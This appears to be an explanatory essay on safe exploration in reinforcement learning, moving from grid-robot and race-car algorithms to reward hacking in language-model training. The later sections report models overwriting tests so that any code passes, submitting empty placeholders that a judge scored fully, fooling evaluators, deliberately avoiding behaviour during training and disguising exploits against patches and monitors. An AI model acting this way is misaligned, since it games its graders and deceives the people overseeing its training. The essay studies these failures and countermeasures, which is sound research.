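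Suppose the grid robot stands at one end of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 6. Their true safety values are 5, 5, 4, 3, 2.2, 1 and −1, and the threshold is 0, so only cell 6 is undesirable. The value changes by at most 2 between neighbouring cells, so L = 2. A single reading is accurate to within 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose every reading happens to equal the true value and the bounds for unvisited cells come from L alone.

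| Cell measured | Lower bound there | Newly certified cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 4, one reading | 1.7 | none |
| 4, seven readings | 2.0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | none |

After the first reading, the value two cells away can't be below 4.5 − 2 × 2 = 0.5, so the robot certifies cells 1 and 2. It goes to cell 2 next because the bounds there are widest, from 0.5 to 9.5. One reading in cell 4 is not enough to certify cell 5, since the value could drop by 2 between them. Cell 4 is now the only expander, so the robot measures it again. Averaging seven readings reduces the error to about 0.2, which is just small enough to certify cell 5. From there, even an exact reading of 1 could not certify cell 6, so the robot stops, having found every safe cell without entering the undesirable one.

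How far the robot goes depends on L. With L = 3, it would stop at cell 3 and never use two safe cells. With L = 0.7, it would judge the whole corridor safe after the first reading, including cell 6, and could drive into that cell.

The safety value also has to change before the agent reaches the danger. If the robot read 1 in every safe cell and 0 in every undesirable one, with a threshold of 0.5, the value could fall by 1 in a single step, so the robot could not use any reading to certify a neighbouring cell as safe. Many penalty and constraint methods use human labels of this kind, which can't serve as g on their own.

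Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually certifies every state it can safely reach, to within a preset accuracy. The proof also requires a known limit on how irregular g can be, and actions that always have the same effect.

### Being able to get back

A safe state can still be a dead end. If the robot could drop off a ledge into cell 3 but not climb back up, it would be correct to certify the cell as safe, but the robot would be stranded there. The third step of SafeMDP excludes such cells unless another certified path leads back.

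This requirement goes back to *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), which studied agents without a reliable map. It calls a policy *δ-safe* if, when the agent is recalled at a random time, a return policy can bring it home with probability at least δ. For a robot helicopter, that means being able to land safely whenever the experiment ends.

They define safety for policies rather than states because an action that is acceptable once can be too risky when repeated. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of an unrecoverable fall each time it crosses an icy bridge. If it crosses once and comes back, it gets home with probability 0.9² = 0.81, which meets the safety threshold of δ = 0.8. Making the trip twice lowers the probability to 0.66, which is below the threshold, but a list of safe states couldn't distinguish the two plans because they visit the same states.

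Uncertainty about the map adds two complications. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the agent is certain that a way back exists but doesn't know which of two actions leads back. The trip is unsafe because a single return policy has to work on both possible maps, and neither action does. Averaging the maps can also hide danger. Suppose the only way home is through a door that is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average map, the door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that tries up to ten times appears to have a 99.9% chance of getting home, when the real chance is 50%.

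Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that an ordinary planner can check. It subtracts a correction for uncertainty about each action's outcome from the probability of getting home. For the door, the corrected probability is 0, even though the true one is 50%. The stricter condition keeps the method safe, but it can also rule out trips that would have met the original requirement.

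SafeMDP avoids most of this difficulty by assuming a known map, which lets it check whether the agent can return from a state separately from whether that state is safe.

### Earning reward at a lower computing cost

SafeMDP explores but doesn't pursue a task. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, added a second phase in which the agent maximises reward inside the region certified as safe. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, also keeps an *optimistic* safe set of all states that might still prove safe. It can end the exploration phase early when expanding the certified region no longer looks useful for increasing reward.

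Both algorithms use Gaussian processes, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about 1,000 times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, stores a few running totals for each cell. A new measurement changes only the totals within a fixed distance λ, so an update takes the same time however long the agent explores.

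With equal weights and N readings nearby, the error bound is

β = L · λ + (σ / N) · √(1 + N) · √(2 ln(2|S| √(1 + N) / δ))

where σ is the noise level, |S| is the number of cells and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With the settings from their 20 × 20 grid test, β is 0.33 after one reading, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It can never fall below L · λ = 0.08, because readings from neighbouring cells may differ from the value in the cell itself.

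This floor also limits the guarantee for the finished policy. Murali and colleagues prove that the policy's return is within 2β/(1 − γ) of the best safe policy's, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this bound is at least 16. If each step earns at most 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the theorem allows the policy to fall short of the best safe policy by 16% of that maximum.

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP on a 40 × 40 map of real Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe. CoLSAFE-MDP completed its exploration in 0.79 seconds of computing time with no violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one. They also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified 1,979 safe states, against 674 for SNO-MDP. The first figure can't be a correct count of distinct cells, because the map has only 1,600 and about a sixth of those are unsafe.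 The speed advantage doesn't depend on that count. However, CoLSAFE-MDP needs more exploration steps, and for a rover the extra driving may outweigh the savings in computing time.

### Starting from a cautious policy

A race car's states don't come as a list of cells, and no one can predict exactly how each turn of the wheel will move it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) starts from a safe policy instead of a set of safe states. This cautious prior policy may come from a simulator or recorded data, and it can perform the task poorly as long as it keeps the expected cost within the budget.

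Their algorithm, SOOPER, learns a model of the environment that also estimates its own uncertainty. Before each action, it checks whether

cost so far + γ^t · Q_c(s, a) < d

where t is the number of steps so far and d is the budget. Q_c is a pessimistic estimate of the cost if the agent takes action a and then hands over to the prior policy. It adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. If the sum reaches the budget, the prior policy acts instead.

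Suppose a car with a cost budget of 1 has accumulated a cost of 0.3 and could take a tight line between two tyres. Ignoring discounting, the model predicts a further cost of 0.4 and adds 0.5 for uncertainty. The total is 1.2, so the prior policy takes over and drives around the tyres. After more episodes near the tyres, the uncertainty penalty falls to 0.1 and the total to 0.8, so the car may take the tight line.

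The switch resembles the backup policies that block unsafe actions at run time, but SOOPER also uses it to guide learning. The agent trains on simulated rollouts from its model, each ending where the prior policy would take over. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. If that estimate is 10, the agent gains by finding a route that earns more without triggering the switch. An extra reward for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that could enlarge the set of policies it can show to be safe.

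Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's policy keeps its expected cost within the budget. They also bound the *regret*, the total return lost during learning compared with always using the best safe policy. Apart from a factor that depends on how complicated the environment is, regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so quadrupling the number of episodes roughly halves the average loss per episode.

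The proof needs four assumptions:

- random disturbances follow a normal distribution
- the environment's motion, rewards and costs are Lipschitz continuous, with known constants
- the true motion has limited complexity, with a known limit
- the prior policy meets the budget in every environment the initial model considers plausible, and its expected cost from any state is no higher than that of the best safe policy

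The last assumption is hard to meet. A policy trained in a simulator may be safe from the usual starting positions but not from the middle of a fast corner, where SOOPER may switch to it.

In five simulated tasks where the prior policy had trained under slightly wrong physics, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning. It also did at least as well as every competing method that stayed within the budget. In the most convincing test, a real remote-controlled race car making 60 control decisions per second had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and stayed within the budget. The practical version estimates uncertainty from how much several neural networks disagree, and the proof does not cover this method.

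### Requiring safety in every sampled model

Several of the same researchers argue that pessimistic penalties make an agent too cautious and that rewards for exploration are hard to tune. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), they propose SBSRL, an algorithm that draws several possible environments from its model and tests each candidate policy in all of them. If a policy drives cleanly in nine simulated versions of the car but hits a tyre and exceeds the budget in the tenth, the agent can't use it. As real data arrive, the algorithm adjusts every version to match, and more policies pass.

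This is safe if at least one sampled environment is close to the real one. Suppose a sample has a one in ten chance of being close enough in each state variable. With three variables, one sample in 1,000 is close in all of them, and the agent needs about 3,000 samples to be 95% sure of having one. With six variables, it needs about 3 million. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem can require many samples, but report that far fewer were enough in practice. The theorem also requires a margin below the budget, and this margin grows with the square of the episode's length.

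SBSRL treats exploration as another constraint, requiring the expected uncertainty along the planned route to total at least a set amount. If the most rewarding safe policy already passes through enough uncertain states, the agent uses it unchanged. Exploration ends when no safe policy meets the requirement any more.

SBSRL had no violations in five runs on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart from a hanging start, and came close to the best possible return. A version that checked safety only in the average model violated the constraint in both tasks. In three runs on the real race car, SBSRL improved on its initial policy and stayed safe, while checking only the average model scored worse on safety during training. The race car results show, on a physical system, the same weakness that Moldovan and Abbeel had described for average maps.

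### How far expansion can go

An agent that learns only from safe experience may never identify everything that is safe. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask what the largest attainable region is. Their algorithm, Safe Equilibrium Exploration (SEE), keeps a list of possible next states for every action in every state. It first finds the largest set of states and actions from which the agent can stay safe even if the worst listed outcome always happens. The agent then explores this whole set and uses the results to shorten the lists outside it.

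Suppose the agent has tried an action at speed 4 and ended up at position 5. It has never tried the action at speed 5, where its list of possible results includes every position from 0 to 10, and positions above 8 are undesirable. With L = 2, changing the speed by 1 can change the result by at most 2, so the list shrinks to positions 3 to 7. The agent can then use the action if it can stay safe starting from any of those positions.

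Yang and colleagues prove that the usable set never shrinks and the lists never grow. The process ends when both stop changing, a state they call the *equilibrium*. They also prove that the usable set cannot expand beyond the first set unless data from inside that set can rule out outcomes outside it, which is why some form of smoothness is necessary.

The equilibrium can be much smaller than the region that is truly safe. The table shows the results for three simulated tasks.

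| Task | Rounds until expansion stopped | Share of the truly feasible set found |
|---|---|---|
| Object accelerating along a line | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52.05% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 95.78% |

None of them had any violations. Part of the shortfall may come from the algorithm, because shortening the lists as far as possible is another NP-hard problem, which SEE solves only approximately.

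A slight overestimate of L can stop exploration almost completely. For the object on a line, the true value of L is 1.73. With an estimate of 1.90, SEE still found the whole feasible set, but with 2.00 it found only 1.08% of it. If SEE certifies almost nothing in the first round, it has no new data for the second. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high estimate and lowering it until the agent makes progress, but never below the true value.

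An agent that doesn't know the true value of L can't tell when to stop lowering its estimate. The researchers suggest estimating L from the steepest changes in recorded data, but safe data may not include the steepest part. In the corridor, the largest change between neighbouring cells from 0 to 4 is 1. A robot that used L = 1 would certify cell 6 as safe after seven readings in cell 4, because it would have no record of the steeper drop ahead.

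Some safe regions also lie beyond unsafe ones. A robot on one bank of a river can't confirm that the far bank is safe if every path there leads through deep water. SBSRL has the same limitation with policies. Its guarantee compares the agent only with safe policies reachable from the initial ones through gradual changes that are safe at every stage.

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) gives up expansion. People provide a random behaviour policy that stays inside a safe set, and the agent learns only from that policy's rollouts. The policy can be poor at the task, because Q-learning, an off-policy method that estimates the value of each action, can combine useful parts of many poor rollouts. A robot that wanders over unmarked cells could learn the detour this way. Training keeps the finished policy close to the behaviour policy, so the agent is unlikely to use a safe shortcut that the behaviour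 policy never takes. In practice, the method also allows a small probability of unsafe visits.

### Without a safe start or smoothness

Every method so far begins with a safe state or policy and assumes that danger is at least partly predictable. Wachi and Sui point out that without a safe starting point, an agent has no acceptable first action, and that if danger were completely unpredictable, the agent couldn't infer anything about actions it has not tried.

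*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows the consequences of exploring without knowing where the danger lies, for an agent that has to learn to do well in any environment. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its expected future reward eventually approaches that of the best policy, whatever the true environment is. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes a theoretical agent that achieves this in every environment a computer could simulate, provided it plans only a limited distance ahead.

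An agent that has never opened a certain door can't rule out that the highest reward lies behind it, because some possible environment fits everything the agent has seen and has the reward there. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to keep trying everything, including long sequences of actions, infinitely often. If it does, every event that remains possible eventually happens, including the agent's own destruction. The agent is therefore either destroyed or "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for no longer being able to bring about its own destruction.

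Exploring only occasionally doesn't solve the problem. If the agent enters a trap with a probability of 0.1% per day, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 days and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. If it instead explores less and less, with a probability of 0.01/n² on day n, it has about a 98% chance of never entering the trap. But it also has about a 98% chance of never opening an equally unfamiliar door with a large reward behind it, so it is no longer asymptotically optimal.

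The theorem assumes that the environment does not provide near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that recognised such an environment could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that their results hold without this assumption for all existing asymptotically optimal agents.

The result is strong but applies to a very ambitious goal. It doesn't apply to SafeMDP, which aims only for the states it can safely reach, in environments where the Lipschitz constant is correct. Asymptotic optimality is also an odd standard for safety, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its *current* situation, so an agent in a trap where nothing it does matters still counts as optimal.

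### Asking for help

An agent can learn about a trap from someone else instead of discovering it itself. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2024) studies this possibility. At each step, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes this payoff, because in reality people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

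The main assumption is *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor called safe for one input is probably also safe for a similar input. The agent therefore needs a measure of distance between inputs, but not the complete set of hypotheses about the world that a Bayesian method would need.

Suppose an agent asks the mentor for help whenever its input differs by more than 0.05 from every input the mentor has already judged. If the input is one number between 0 and 1, the agent asks at most 20 times, however long it runs. The limit rises to 400 for two such numbers and about 10 trillion for ten, if distance is the largest difference in any one number. A smaller threshold would reduce the risk of each unassisted action but increase the number of questions. The number of questions is therefore easiest to limit when only a few features of a situation matter for safety.

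An agent can easily avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so the follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), adds reward. It proves that an agent with a mentor can earn high reward even in environments with traps. Only two earlier lines of work, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy (2019), had used outside help to bound regret on reward in such environments. Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of states, which makes them useless for an agent that sees through a camera.

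Kosoy's result is also stronger in that the agent can eventually earn optimal reward when learning from an imperfect mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The 2025 guarantee allows an imperfect mentor too, but does not ensure optimal reward in that case.

These results don't contradict Cohen and colleagues, because the mentor supplies information that an unaided agent could get only by entering the trap. The agent still relies on a form of smoothness, since the mentor's answer about one situation has to apply to similar ones. This assumption can fail if the measure of distance between situations ignores the feature that matters. For example, two camera images of a crossing may be almost identical pixel by pixel even though the light is red in one and green in the other. The mentor must also recognise the danger and be available before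 the agent acts.

### When the model is wrong

In an environment without traps, an agent with a wrong model can make a mistake and learn from it, but an agent that falls into a trap may be unable to recover. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of entering a trap in the first episode because its model wrongly marks the trap as safe, and that it then loses the reward from all later episodes. Averaged over all episodes, the agent's expected regret is at least about 1% of the reward it could have earned, however long it runs.

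The 2026 guarantees exclude this case by assumption. SOOPER's bound requires a model class that contains the true environment, and it holds with probability 1 − δ, so it does not cover what happens otherwise. SOOPER and SBSRL also learn in episodes with a reset after each, so even a severe failure does not carry over to the next one. Both papers list learning without resets as future work.

Yang and colleagues discuss a *misspecified* model, one whose possible outcomes do not include the true one. The agent remains safe if the worst outcome its model considers is at least as dangerous as what really happens. For example, a car can avoid crashing with a wrong model if the model overestimates its stopping distance. However, the agent can't check this condition for actions it has not tried, and the result doesn't show how much reward it would lose. Bounding regret when the environment contains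 traps and the agent's model is wrong remains an open problem.

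## How does the problem appear when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* treats the prompt plus everything written so far as the state, and the next token as the action. If the model can use tools, such as a code interpreter or a web browser, the state also includes their results, and some strings of tokens are tool calls that act on something outside the text. A rollout is one complete answer, or a whole session of reasoning and tool calls.

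For language models, the region marked as undesirable is usually a kind of behaviour. For example, in *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. A program gave each solution 0.5 points if the code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models also had permission to overwrite the tests, although the prompt never suggested it. A model could therefore earn the full 3.5 points by solving the problem or by writing tests that any code would pass. Researchers call the second method *reward hacking*, and a trick that earns reward through a flaw in the scoring is an *exploit*.

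### What text takes away

Many methods for safe exploration rely on a measure of distance that helps predict safety, and text has no comparable measure. SafeMDP could certify an unvisited cell because neighbouring cells have similar safety values. In Wu and Tang's experiment, however, a small edit could make a real test worthless: the model only had to replace a line that checks the result with one that prints a message. Legitimate solutions to the same problem can also differ widely, with almost no lines in common.

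SafeMDP and SOOPER also start from a known safe set or a cautious policy. For language models, the closest equivalent is the model before reinforcement learning, which may not be safe. From the first training step, Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite the tests in a large fraction of rollouts.

Nobody can mark every text a language model might produce, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Trainers instead use a *grader*, which may be a program, a model trained on human judgements, or another language model with written instructions. A grader that is a model makes errors, as any learned marker does, and training moves the policy towards the exploits it misses. Long sessions are harder to grade because each step can be harmless on its own even when the whole sequence is harmful. OpenAI writes that safety for long-running models requires asking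 what a sequence of actions is working toward, as well as whether each action is allowed.

Safe exploration is in one respect easier for language models than for robots. A model that rewrites a test inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, damages nothing of value, and the main harm is that it learns to do it again. But once the model's tool calls can reach real systems, a violation during training can hurt people, just as a robot's collision can.

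### Penalising drift from a reference model

Trainers often keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the *reference model*, and penalise the policy for moving away from it. The policy π then maximises

J(π) − β · D_KL(π, π_ref)

where D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, β is the weight of the penalty and π_ref is the reference model. CPO uses the same divergence to limit each single update, while the drift penalty applies to the total distance from the start. The best policy under this objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to

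π_ref(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

where R(y) is the answer's reward. Suppose an exploit earns 1 point more than any other answer, and the reference model uses it once in 10,000 rollouts. With β = 0.2, the best policy uses it in 1.5% of rollouts. With β = 0.1 the share is 69%, and with β = 0.05 it is over 99.99%. A strong penalty does hold the exploit back, but it equally holds back an honest solution that the reference model rarely finds, because the penalty depends only on how unusual an answer is.

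Wu and Tang used a penalty weight of 0.001. At that weight, a policy that always does something the reference model does once in 10,000 rollouts loses 0.001 × log(10,000), or about 0.009 points, while passing the tests adds 3. Their algorithm rescales rewards, so the two numbers aren't exactly comparable, but such a weak penalty could hardly have prevented the exploit. After training, Phi-4-mini exploited the tests in 99.9% of evaluation rollouts and Llama in 78.9%.

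Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploration Hacking* that when all the rollouts in a group are identical, the reward provides no learning signal and only the drift penalty remains. This penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model, which helps if that model mostly avoids the marked behaviour.

### Separate models for reward and cost

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns from their choices to score answers. Because a single score combines helpfulness and harm, a harmful answer can still score well if it is very helpful. In 2023 Dai and colleagues proposed Safe RLHF, which applies the constrained approach to language models. People judge each pair once for helpfulness and once for harm. One model learns a reward from the helpfulness judgements, and another learns a cost that is positive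 for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Training maximises the expected reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the expected cost below a limit.

The limit applies to the average cost, as in other constrained Markov decision processes, and negative costs make the limit more permissive because they offset positive ones. If 95% of answers have a cost of −1 and 5% have a cost of +10, the average is −0.45. The policy meets a limit of zero even though one answer in 20 is seriously harmful.

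*IR³* (2026) applies a similar separation to reward hacking. It splits the reward that a trained model appears to follow into a clean part and a part that comes from exploits, and proposes four ways to retrain the model:

- maximise only the clean part
- subtract the exploit part as a penalty
- limit the exploit part with a constraint
- sample several answers to each prompt, keep those with a high clean reward and little exploitation, and train the model to imitate them

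Imitation takes less computation than the other three, but it needs some clean answers among the samples, and a policy that almost always exploits rarely produces any.

### Groups in which every rollout exploits

Many language models now learn through *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero, as happened when all the grid robot's rollouts took the short route.

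Suppose a model exploits the tests in 99% of rollouts, and the trainers then build a grader that detects the exploit. A group of eight rollouts contains no honest attempt with probability 0.99^8, or about 92%. The model can learn from the other 8% of groups, but only if the grader scores an honest attempt differently from an exploit.

Scoring the exploit at zero may not be enough. Phi-4-mini solved about 15% of the problems after training without access to the tests. At that success rate, only 0.15% of all rollouts are both honest and correct. If failed honest attempts also score zero, as they would without the points for compiling, only 1.2% of groups contain rollouts with different scores. If the exploit scores −1, even a failed honest attempt scores above average, and the share rises to nearly 8%. Ranking exploits below honest failure therefore provides a training signal much more often.

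When a group contains both good and bad rollouts, the signal can be strong. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with two possible rewards, each good rollout has an advantage of √(n⁻/n⁺), where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of good and bad rollouts in the group. One honest attempt among seven exploits has an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, while each exploit has −0.38. A larger penalty would not change these values.

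The same formula explains how an exploit can take over. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write fast programs for graphics processors. When a smaller model could not write a correct program, it often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on. These copies were probably the only rollouts in their groups that earned a reward, so normalisation gave them disproportionate weight. The researchers switched to a more capable model, which found subtler shortcuts, such as speeding up only the trivial operations. They responded with stricter checks that gave such answers zero reward.

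When all of a model's responses to a prompt get the same reward, the prompt contributes no gradient. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as partly an advantage, because training then concentrates on prompts that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. But a prompt on which the model always exploits the reward function looks the same as one it has mastered. The same problem occurs with models that call tools, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls prompts with identical rewards "zero-variance prompts".

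Several methods restore a signal by changing the group:

- *EmoGavel* (2026) adds the known correct answer to a group in which every answer was wrong. Engineers could add a recorded honest solution to a group of exploits in the same way, much as a robot can imitate a human driver. This requires someone to have an honest solution.
- *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds artificial answers with zero reward to a group in which every answer was right. One such addition to a group of eight gives each real answer an advantage of 0.33. If the eight answers are exploits that the grader missed, this would strengthen the exploit.
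- With the fixed scores of +1 and −1 that Nie and colleagues tested, a group of eight recognised exploits pushes the policy away from the exploit, though not towards any particular alternative.

### Falling entropy

How often a group contains a contrast depends on how varied the policy's rollouts are. Researchers track this variety with *entropy*, which for the next token in state s is

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s)

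with the sum taken over all possible tokens a. The entropy is zero if the model always writes the same token. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages this value over the tokens of many answers to measure how much the whole policy explores.

*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) reports a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. If every token were a choice between two options and the entropy used natural logarithms, the probability of the rarer option would have fallen from about 4.6% to 1.3%. At any one choice, the chance that a group of eight samples included the rarer option would have fallen from 31% to 10%.

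The decline in entropy reinforces itself, because training makes the rewarded rollouts more likely and the next groups then contain fewer alternatives to compare them with. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the decline mainly to tokens with a positive advantage and proposes changing their weight in the update. It also finds that the limit on the size of updates, the use of older rollouts and the diversity of the training data affect how entropy changes. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead applies an adaptive drift penalty to low-entropy tokens, where the policy is most at risk of losing its alternatives. However, a policy with too much entropy writes incoherent text.

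Average entropy also does not reliably show whether a policy has settled on a particular exploit. A model can vary the wording of its explanation, the names of its variables and the layout of its code while still overwriting the tests every time. To detect this, trainers need to count how often the exploit occurs and how many groups of sampled responses contain an alternative.

### How exploits take hold and persist

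Wu and Tang's models came to rely on the exploit in three phases. In roughly the first 10 training steps, they often rewrote the tests but usually failed, because the new tests still contained checks that their solutions could not pass. Over the next 15 steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with tests that always passed, and they mostly used this exploit for the rest of the 200-step run. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

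The models seem to have returned to the exploit because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer, still returned to the exploit. They also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. Lowering that limit from 50 to 10 made both models return to the exploit sooner. This is good evidence of a causal effect, since the limit changed only the amount of reward from honest solutions. An apparent recovery early in training can therefore be temporary.

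A reward curve can rise without revealing that the model has found an exploit. *Debate as Reward* (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas and used a judge model to compare each proposal with the abstract of a real paper. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs, then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by epoch 11. The model had learned to submit empty placeholders, and the judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract and gave full marks. The researchers discovered this by reading answers with perfect scores, then changed the judge.

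*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model whose reward came from an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions. After a long period of improvement, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to make the evaluator approve wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the true answer for either 10% or 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. A few reliable labels may therefore do much to prevent this kind of failure, at least in tasks with known answers.

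The same behaviour can also persist without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games that contained a deliberate loophole. Three of the five models found it, often only after several games, and a model that had used it once almost always used it again. The models' parameters did not change, so they must have relied on the record of earlier games in their context. Clearing that record might end the behaviour, but an exploit learned through training would remain in the model's parameters.

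Reinforcement learning seems to make exploits more common. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through reinforcement learning, exploited tool-use tasks at a substantially higher rate than the related model DeepSeek-V3 did on the same tasks. This is only one pair of models, and other researchers have had trouble producing exploits at all. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* covers about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and reinforcement learning produced less reward hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily carry exploits over from one problem to another. Wu and Tang's unmitigated Qwen3 models exploited the tests 75% to 79% of the time, but the same exploit worked on every problem. An exploit probably spreads faster when a model can reuse it this way.

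Reward hacking may do damage beyond the exploited task. Wu and Tang cite a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The study found that reward hacking in production training can lead to broader misalignment.

In *exploration hacking*, a model deliberately avoids a behaviour during training so that training can't reinforce it. Jang and colleagues have demonstrated successful resistance only in models they fine-tuned to resist, but current frontier models have shown explicit reasoning about exploration hacking when they had enough information about their training.

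### Penalising what a grader recognises

Wu and Tang tested several ways to discourage the exploit during training. In one, another language model judged whether each rollout appeared to exploit the evaluator, and training penalised the rollouts it flagged. The judge's instructions did not mention rewriting tests.

Their own method looks at the model's internal activity. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut, and used 60 of them to calculate the average difference in the model's activations. The resulting direction gives each rollout a shortcut score. If the score is above the group's average by z standard deviations, training multiplies the rollout's reward by

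1 − α / (1 + e^(−z))

where α sets the strength. For an exploit with z = 1 and a reward of 3.5, α = 1 leaves 0.94 points, which is still more than the 0.5 points for code that compiles but fails the tests. With α = 2, the reward becomes −1.6. This probably explains why raising α from 1 to 2 reduced Phi-4-mini's exploit rate from 84.0% to 24.9%, since only the stronger setting makes the exploit worse than honest failure.

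The table compares the finished models. Wu and Tang measured each model's exploit rate when it had access to the tests and the share of problems it solved when it did not.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: exploits | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama: exploits | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tests, no countermeasure | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Access to tests, judge's penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
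| Access to tests, shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access to tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Both countermeasures helped a great deal, but neither came close to the results of training in which the exploit was impossible. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is simpler than their method, and they granted access only to study the behaviour. The countermeasures also had the easier task of keeping an exploit from taking hold in a new run, rather than removing one that a model already uses 99% of the time. The shortcut score would be weak at removing an established exploit because it compares each rollout with its group. If every rollout in the group were an exploit, it would penalise roughly half of them for small differences.

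A grader also needs updating as the policy finds new exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a system called Dynalize. Periodically, a language model reads training rollouts and looks for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to favour. It writes a penalty for each pattern, and a judge then applies the penalties to every rollout. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward but eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks. With Dynalize, training could continue for longer and gave better results on those benchmarks. Dynalize still improved results after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the patterns it had found. It can penalise a pattern only after the pattern appears in some rollouts, so it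 limits how far an exploit spreads but doesn't prevent the first cases.

Repeated corrections can teach a policy to disguise an exploit. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models searched for loopholes in simulated rules, such as those for drug patents and credit cards, while a program kept adding patches. New loopholes accumulated over 100 rounds in five environments. Many patches addressed how an exploit looked instead of how it worked, so later answers often used the same mechanism in wording that complied better with the patches. Loopholes learned through reinforcement learning lasted much longer than those found by searching over prompts.

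*Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the same concern about real development. Companies fix each exploit they find, which probably leaves the ones that are harder to catch. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also warns that training against a monitor could produce evasive behaviour. As with the boat in the lagoon, better exploration wouldn't solve this. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapts a set of small grid worlds for language models, reaches a similar conclusion.

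### When models reach outside the sandbox

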